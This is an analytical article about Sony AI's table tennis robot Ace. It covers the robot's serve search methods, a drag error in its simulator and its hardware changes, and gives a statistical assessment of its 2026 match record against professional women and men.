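A genetic algorithm keeps the best serves from each batch and randomly changes them to produce the next. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of which settings produce good serves and uses it to choose which to try next. Torrente and colleagues ran each method 200 times in simulation. The Bayesian method finished with a 15% higher average score and found no legal serve in 4 runs, compared with 11 for the genetic algorithm.

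Vibration and air currents make each toss slightly different, and after 0.7 seconds the ball can be about a centimetre from its expected position. A serve planned for one exact path may then fail. From November 2025, the program simulated every serve with several recorded tosses and scored it by its average result, which favoured serves that tolerated small differences in the toss.

Sony AI says this greatly reduced the number of serves it had to discard. But in a later test, only 54 of 100 planned serves worked on the real robot without adjustment. Unusual tosses, calibration errors and inaccurate physics each caused roughly a third of the failures.

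Sony AI also mirrored the serves so that Ace could serve from the left as well as the right. This gave opponents more to learn, although fewer of the left-side serves were added to the library. In February 2026 the team let the arm accelerate harder while serving, after finding that the motors had spare strength. From then on, Ace's serves had more spin than those of the professionals it played.

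### A larger policy with nine skills

Sony AI reports that the larger networks earned substantially more reward in training but does not say how much more. Most of the added size was in the critic, which Ace does not use in matches, so enlarging it did not slow the robot's reactions.

In April 2025, Ace needed several policies to vary its play. The 2026 policy could do this alone because its input included a chosen skill. Each of the nine skills combined a place to aim (left, middle or right) with topspin, backspin or a free choice of spin.

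Sony AI also trained the new policy on shots from stronger opponents. These shots gave Ace less time to react, so the team added a reward for getting into position early. The reward depended on how freely the arm could move when it hit the ball. It was larger if Ace left more time between the bounce and the hit, and smaller if the base had to travel far during that time. Ace could therefore earn the most reward by moving before the ball bounced.

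### The drag error

Playing stronger opponents also exposed a mistake in the simulator, which had overestimated drag, the air resistance that slows the ball. Dürr said that as the smashes became harder, the team noticed that the real ball stayed up longer than the simulator predicted.

Drag is usually calculated as ½CρAv², where ρ is air density, A is the ball's cross-sectional area, v is its speed, and C is the drag coefficient, which reflects how air flows around the ball. The standard table tennis model keeps C constant. Sony AI's April 2025 model apparently did too, since *Physics Models for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Professional-Level Robot Table Tennis* (Conti, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists other coefficients that the model varied with speed but does not list C.

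C actually falls as the ball gets faster. From match recordings, Conti and colleagues estimated it at 0.55 for a ball moving at 2.5 metres per second and 0.47 at 17.5 metres per second with little spin. At that speed, some heavy spins reduced it to 0.37. A simulation that uses a constant C suited to slow balls therefore slows a smash too much. Gravity then has more time to pull the simulated ball down over the same distance, so it lands too short.

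To estimate the error roughly, suppose a ball without spin leaves the racket horizontally at 17.5 metres per second, 30 centimetres above the table. It would land about 3.55 metres away with a coefficient of 0.55, and about 3.64 metres away with 0.47. A shot that lands 5 centimetres inside the end of the table in the simulator would actually miss by about 4 centimetres.

The error could hurt Ace both when it received a smash and when it hit one. An incoming ball would arrive faster and higher than in the policy's training. Dürr said that some of Ace's own hardest shots landed on the table in simulation but flew too far in reality. Weaker opponents seldom hit the ball hard enough for this to matter. A stronger player could exploit the error by noticing that Ace had trouble with fast balls, even without knowing why.

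The new model varies the drag coefficient with both speed and spin. Compared with the model in the *Nature* article, it reduced the typical error in the ball's predicted position during flight from 9.7 to 8.1 millimetres, and reduced the larger errors by more.

The simulator's biggest problem was probably the contact between ball and racket, not drag. Conti and colleagues found that this contact, which depends on exactly where the ball hits the rubber, caused most of the remaining error. With the new models, the predicted landing point of Ace's shots was still typically off by 15 centimetres, compared with 37 for the standard model. The researchers do not give this figure for the April 2025 model.

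An experiment by Bi and colleagues gives some idea of how much a poor ball model can reduce the number of shots a robot returns. They replayed 200 recorded shots by professionals to a policy trained in simulation. It returned 81 when a simple physics model predicted the ball's path and 117 when a network trained on real shots did. They do not report using this network in Ace's matches, and their physics model was cruder than the one Sony AI used in 2026, so Ace's own gain was probably smaller.

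### A lighter base, stronger motors and faster detection

Before the April 2025 matches, Sony AI had used a computer method to remove unnecessary material from parts of the arm while keeping them stiff enough. It then applied the method to two parts of the base, the pedestal and the beam that carries the arm over the table, making the base 4.1 kilograms lighter.

The team also fitted larger motors to the arm's first two rotating joints. In recorded matches against elite players, the second joint had come within about 6% of its motor's maximum torque, or turning force. Mukai and colleagues predicted that the upgrade would raise this margin to 54%, but their calculation also included lighter plastic gears, which the team rejected because they weren't durable enough. Sony AI says the hardware changes let Ace play more aggressively and, in particular, produce more spin. The predicted margins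 for joints further along the arm were still only 11% to 16%, so those joints may now limit Ace's strokes.

The faster ball detection was a smaller gain. It saves 1.5 milliseconds, in which a ball travelling at 20 metres per second moves about 3 centimetres. Ace already reacted more than 200 milliseconds faster than a person, so this saving is unlikely to have decided many points by itself.

### Why no single change explains the wins

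Sony AI's June post reports no separate tests of the changes. The technical papers test some of them, but only in simulation or on recorded shots. A better serve search or a more accurate ball model should help Ace win points, but these tests cannot show how many.

The changes also depended on one another. A policy trained to hit harder needs motors that can carry out the stroke and a simulator that predicts where the ball will land. Better results against strong players gave the team more data on fast, heavily spinning balls, which it used to improve the simulator and the policy again. Even a test that removed one change at a time might therefore be misleading about how much each change helped.

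Comparing the rounds of matches does not solve the problem, because the opponents changed along with the robot. Serving is the closest to an exception, because Torrente and colleagues give the date of each change and report how Ace did afterwards. They give the share of points won on serve only as a running total, so the last column of the table below is calculated from their figures.

| Matches | Change to the serves | Ace's serves | Won directly | Points won when serving |
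| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | Original method | 177 | 11% | 48% |
| November 2025 | Varied tosses, both sides | 102 | 9% | 56% |
| December 2025 | Bayesian optimisation | 171 | 8% | 56% |
| February 2026 | Harder acceleration | 125 | 2% | 55% |
| March 2026 | More sidespin and topspin serves | 109 | 21% | 61% |
| April 2026 | None listed | 40 | 20% | 65% |

Together, the changes to Ace's serves probably helped. After April 2025, Ace won 57% of the points on its own serve, up from 48%, while its share of points when receiving rose only from about 52% to 54%. If easier opponents or better rallying fully explained the improvement, both shares should have risen by similar amounts. But with so few points, the difference could be chance.

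The separate steps are even harder to interpret. Bayesian optimisation made no visible difference in December, but Ace faced two professionals that month and none in November. Direct points almost disappeared in February, just after the serves had become faster and gained more spin. They jumped in March, after the team had replaced serves that tended to lose points, which suggests that choosing the right serves mattered more than spin. But Ace's opponents had also changed, from Shiomi and two elite players to Kihara, Ryuzaki and Igarashi, who may have found its serves harder to return.

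The figures also leave out the 2026 matches against Nagao, Okano and Ono, though they include a November 2025 round against five elite players that Sony AI's announcements do not mention. Judging by the published scores, Ace served about 159 times on 25 March, but Torrente and colleagues count 109 serves for the whole month and do not explain which points they included.

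## How strong a player the results make Ace

Sony AI wrote in June 2026 that Ace was "capable of consistently outperforming professional players". Ace won 17 of its 24 matches that year. It beat the women almost every time but lost to the men more often than it won.

### Results against women and men

Sony AI's published results table gives a win rate for each player's visit but no totals by sex or umpiring. The totals below are counted from the table's 24 matches, with Ace's wins first.

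| Opponents in 2026 | With external umpires | Internal assessments | All matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four women | 5-0 | 8-1 | 13-1 |
| Four men | 2-3 | 2-3 | 4-6 |
| All eight | 7-3 | 10-4 | 17-7 |

Its record against men was the same with and without external umpires.

If Ace and the women had been equally strong, with an even chance of winning each match, Ace would have had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of winning at least 13 of the 14 matches. Against equally strong men, it would have had a 38% chance of winning four or fewer out of ten, so its results against the men would not be unusual for evenly matched players.

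The best comparison comes from 25 March, when presumably the same version of Ace played one woman and two men. It won all three matches against the woman, Kihara, with 68% of the points. Against the men, Ryuzaki and Igarashi, it won two of five matches and 53% of the points.

Across all its matches against men, Ace won slightly more points than it lost (196 to 178). That lead comes from its play against Okano, whom it beat very easily. Against the other three men, it won 48% of the points.

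The men may simply have been the stronger players, which the separate world rankings for men and women cannot show.

### What so few matches can show

Ace's win rate over a few matches could be far from the rate it would reach over hundreds. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for that long-run rate. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated the interval each time, at least 95% of the intervals would contain the long-run rate.

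The exact binomial interval used below assumes that Ace has the same chance of winning every match and that no result affects another. If that chance were at the lower end of the interval, Ace would win at least as many matches as it did only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, Ace would win that many or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

Ace won three of its five matches against elite players in April 2025, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95% for its win rate. The result is consistent with a robot that usually loses to elite players or one that almost always beats them.

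| Ace's matches | Won | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Elite players, April 2025 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| Professionals, April 2025 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% to 84% |
| Professional women, 2026 | 13 of 14 | 93% | 66% to nearly 100% |
| Professional men, 2026 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12% to 74% |
| All professionals, 2026 | 17 of 24 | 71% | 49% to 87% |

The women's results make it likely that Ace would win at least two-thirds of its matches against similar opponents. The men's results leave a much wider range of possibilities, from rarely beating similar players to beating them three times in four. Measuring a win rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points either way would take about 100 independent matches.

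The win rates in Sony AI's table come from even smaller groups of matches. Five of the nine rates are 100%, and each of those five is based on two or three matches. Winning two matches out of two is compatible with any true win rate above about 16%.

### Repeated matches against the same player

These intervals understate the true uncertainty because matches against the same person are not independent. If a player's style troubles Ace in one match, it will probably trouble Ace in the next too. A player who is tired or out of form may also stay that way for the whole visit. Guilherme Maeda, who leads the evaluation of Ace's performance, told Sony AI that every player has a different style and that new opponents sometimes "reveal flaws that weren't visible before".

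Ace won 37% of the points against Ono and 77% against Okano, so its chance of winning almost certainly depended on the opponent.

By a common approximation, *n* matches are equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent matches, where *m* is the average number of matches per opponent and *ρ* is the correlation between results against the same opponent. Ace played ten matches against four men, so *m* is 2.5. If *ρ* were 0.5, the ten matches would be equivalent to about six independent ones. There are too few results to estimate *ρ* well, but two wins in five, which is also 40%, would have an interval of 5% to 85%.

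Another approach is to count each opponent once. Ace won most of its matches against five of the eight professionals, which gives an interval of 24% to 91% for the share of similar players it would usually beat. The interval assumes the eight were a random sample, which they were not.

Ace played Shiomi six times and several other players twice, but this imbalance did not inflate its overall win rate. Weighting all eight players equally still gives an average of 71%.

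### Whether Ace wins consistently

"Consistently outperforming professional players" could mean that Ace wins most of its matches against professionals, or most of its matches against nearly every professional it meets. The 2026 results support both readings for women of the standard it faced, but neither for men, since Okano was the only man Ace had a winning record against.

Across both groups, Ace won 17 of 24 matches, which is decent evidence that it was more likely than not to win a match against this mix of opponents. But the lower end of the interval is just below 50%, and would be lower after allowing for repeated matches. A different mix would also have changed the result, and Ace might have had a losing record if it had played only men.

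The words "capable of" somewhat weaken Sony AI's claim, but a reader would still expect Ace to beat most professionals. The company also writes in the same post that Ace "often won the majority of matches against each opponent", which is closer to the results.

### What may have raised or lowered Ace's win rate

All eight professionals first played Ace in 2026, and their unfamiliarity with it probably helped the robot. In Ada Derana's *Ping-pong robot Ace makes history by beating top-level human players* (2026), Peter Dürr said the team was still working on the problem of opponents adapting and finding weaknesses.

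But the match results show little sign of this. If Sony AI lists the matches in order, Ace won six of its eight first matches against these players (75%) and 11 of the 16 later ones (69%). This difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. A few matches in one day also don't test what opponents could do with weeks to prepare. Sony AI has since published video highlights, so future opponents will have more to study.

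The short matches probably had little direct effect on the results. Ace won 27 of its 31 games against women and 10 of its 22 against men. If its chance of winning each game stayed at those rates, playing best of five instead of best of three would raise its chance of winning a match from about 95% to 98% against women and lower it from about 43% to 42% against men. The indirect effect could be larger, because longer matches would give opponents more time to work out how to beat Ace.

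Sony AI's results table lists only career-best rankings, which make some opponents look stronger than they were. In April 2026, none of the men was ranked in the top 190, and none of the women in the top 25.

Sony AI and Victas also chose the opponents, and Sony AI's deadline for beating a ranked professional gave it a reason to prefer players whom Ace could beat. But Kihara and Hirano were not easy opponents, and Sony AI published Ace's losses to Ono. The selection may still have favoured Ace unintentionally, for example if the strongest men were too busy to come.

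It is also unclear how much the players had at stake. They were volunteers, and each opponent receives an "appreciation award", according to a photo caption in Sony AI's April post. The company's posts do not mention prize money, and players earn no world ranking points from a private match. Some may have tried less hard than in a tournament, while others may have been especially keen not to lose to a robot on camera.

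Sony AI was still improving Ace during this period, so the combined record for February to April may understate how good the robot was by the end. The confidence intervals are also for an average win rate across several versions of Ace, which may not match the win rate of any single version.

### Why Shiomi's two visits do not show whether people learn to beat Ace

Shiomi, the only one of the eight professionals known to have returned on another day, lost three of four matches on her first visit and both on her second. Two matches are too few to show that experience didn't help her. Even if Ace's chance of beating her had stayed at 75%, its win rate on her first visit, it would have won both matches 56% of the time.

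More matches alone would not have solved the problem, because the robot may have changed between visits. Shiomi could have learned a good deal about Ace while Ace improved even more, perhaps partly by training on shots from her first visit. Her results would then have got worse even though she had become better at playing the version she first faced.

To measure how much players learn from repeated matches against Ace, Sony AI would need several players to face the same version repeatedly. It may already have some useful results. According to its project website, Miyu Sasaki, an elite player who first faced Ace in April 2025, "has since come back for multiple matches" (Sony AI). The company has not published the scores of those matches or said which versions of the robot she played.

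### Hirano's estimate of Ace's ranking

Sony AI wrote in its June post that it had wanted to find out where Ace might rank among top players. It gave no estimate of its own but quoted Miu Hirano, who thought Ace had the potential to be in the top ten among women and was "still around 50th place" among men.

The estimate for women is plausible. Of the players Ace beat, Kihara had the highest ranking at the time, 26th, and Hirano had the highest career ranking, fifth. Ace won all five matches against them and 69% of the points, so it was clearly the better player on those two days. But Ace has not played a woman who was in the top ten at the time. Kihara also came much closer in her third match than in her first, so Ace might not keep up these results against opponents who played it regularly.

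The estimate for men fits the scores less well. A man ranked 50th in the world should usually beat Okano, Igarashi and Ono, who were ranked 193rd, 223rd and 357th in April, and probably Ryuzaki as well. If he had a 70% chance of winning each match against these four, his chance of winning four or fewer out of ten would be about 5%. With an 80% chance per match, it would be less than 1%. These calculations assume the matches are independent, which makes the results look somewhat more surprising than they are.

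There are several possible explanations:

- Hirano may have meant what Ace could achieve with further work. She used the word "potential" about the women's ranking, although "still" suggests that she was describing the present when she turned to the men.
- She played Ace on 21 April, between four and seven weeks after its losses to Ono, Ryuzaki and Igarashi. The robot may have improved since then.
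- The men may be better than their singles rankings suggest, especially if they seldom enter international events. In April Okano was 67th in mixed doubles and Igarashi was 110th in men's doubles, though success in doubles is only indirect evidence of strength in singles.
- Ono may have had a style that was unusually effective against Ace. Without his three matches, Ace's record against men would be four wins and three losses.
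- Hirano may have overestimated Ace. She was giving her first impressions after two defeats, and her own ranking comes from playing women.

The last explanation is probably at least partly right. Even without Ono, four wins and three losses would be a modest record for the 50th-best man in the world. The scores better fit a player at the level of men ranked around 200th, but they come from only four opponents, so Ace's true level could be well above or below that.

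Hirano also thought that Ace was good enough for even top players to practise with. She had never seen adult players use table tennis machines, because the machines were so far from human level. Her opinion of Ace as a practice partner depends less on its exact ranking, since a practice partner can be useful without being able to win.

### Assessments from outside Sony AI

No coach, player or roboticist outside the project appears to have published an estimate of Ace's ranking based on the 2026 matches. Hirano gave her estimate at Sony AI's request.

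John Billingsley, in comments to the Associated Press carried by Fortune, discussed the fairness of Ace's cameras and sensors but did not say how highly it would rank. Walia, who teaches at Nottingham Trent University, does assess Ace's play, but he bases his assessment on the April 2025 matches. He thinks people still combine perception, movement and strategy in ways that are hard for a robot to copy. The later wins do not refute this, because Ace could beat many professionals through fast reactions and steady returns while remaining weaker at strategy.

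Bezmalinović reports that in April 2026, after Ace had beaten Kihara, Sony AI's researchers said the robot had not yet reached world-class level. Ace is not known to have played anyone who was in the world's top 25 at the time of the match.
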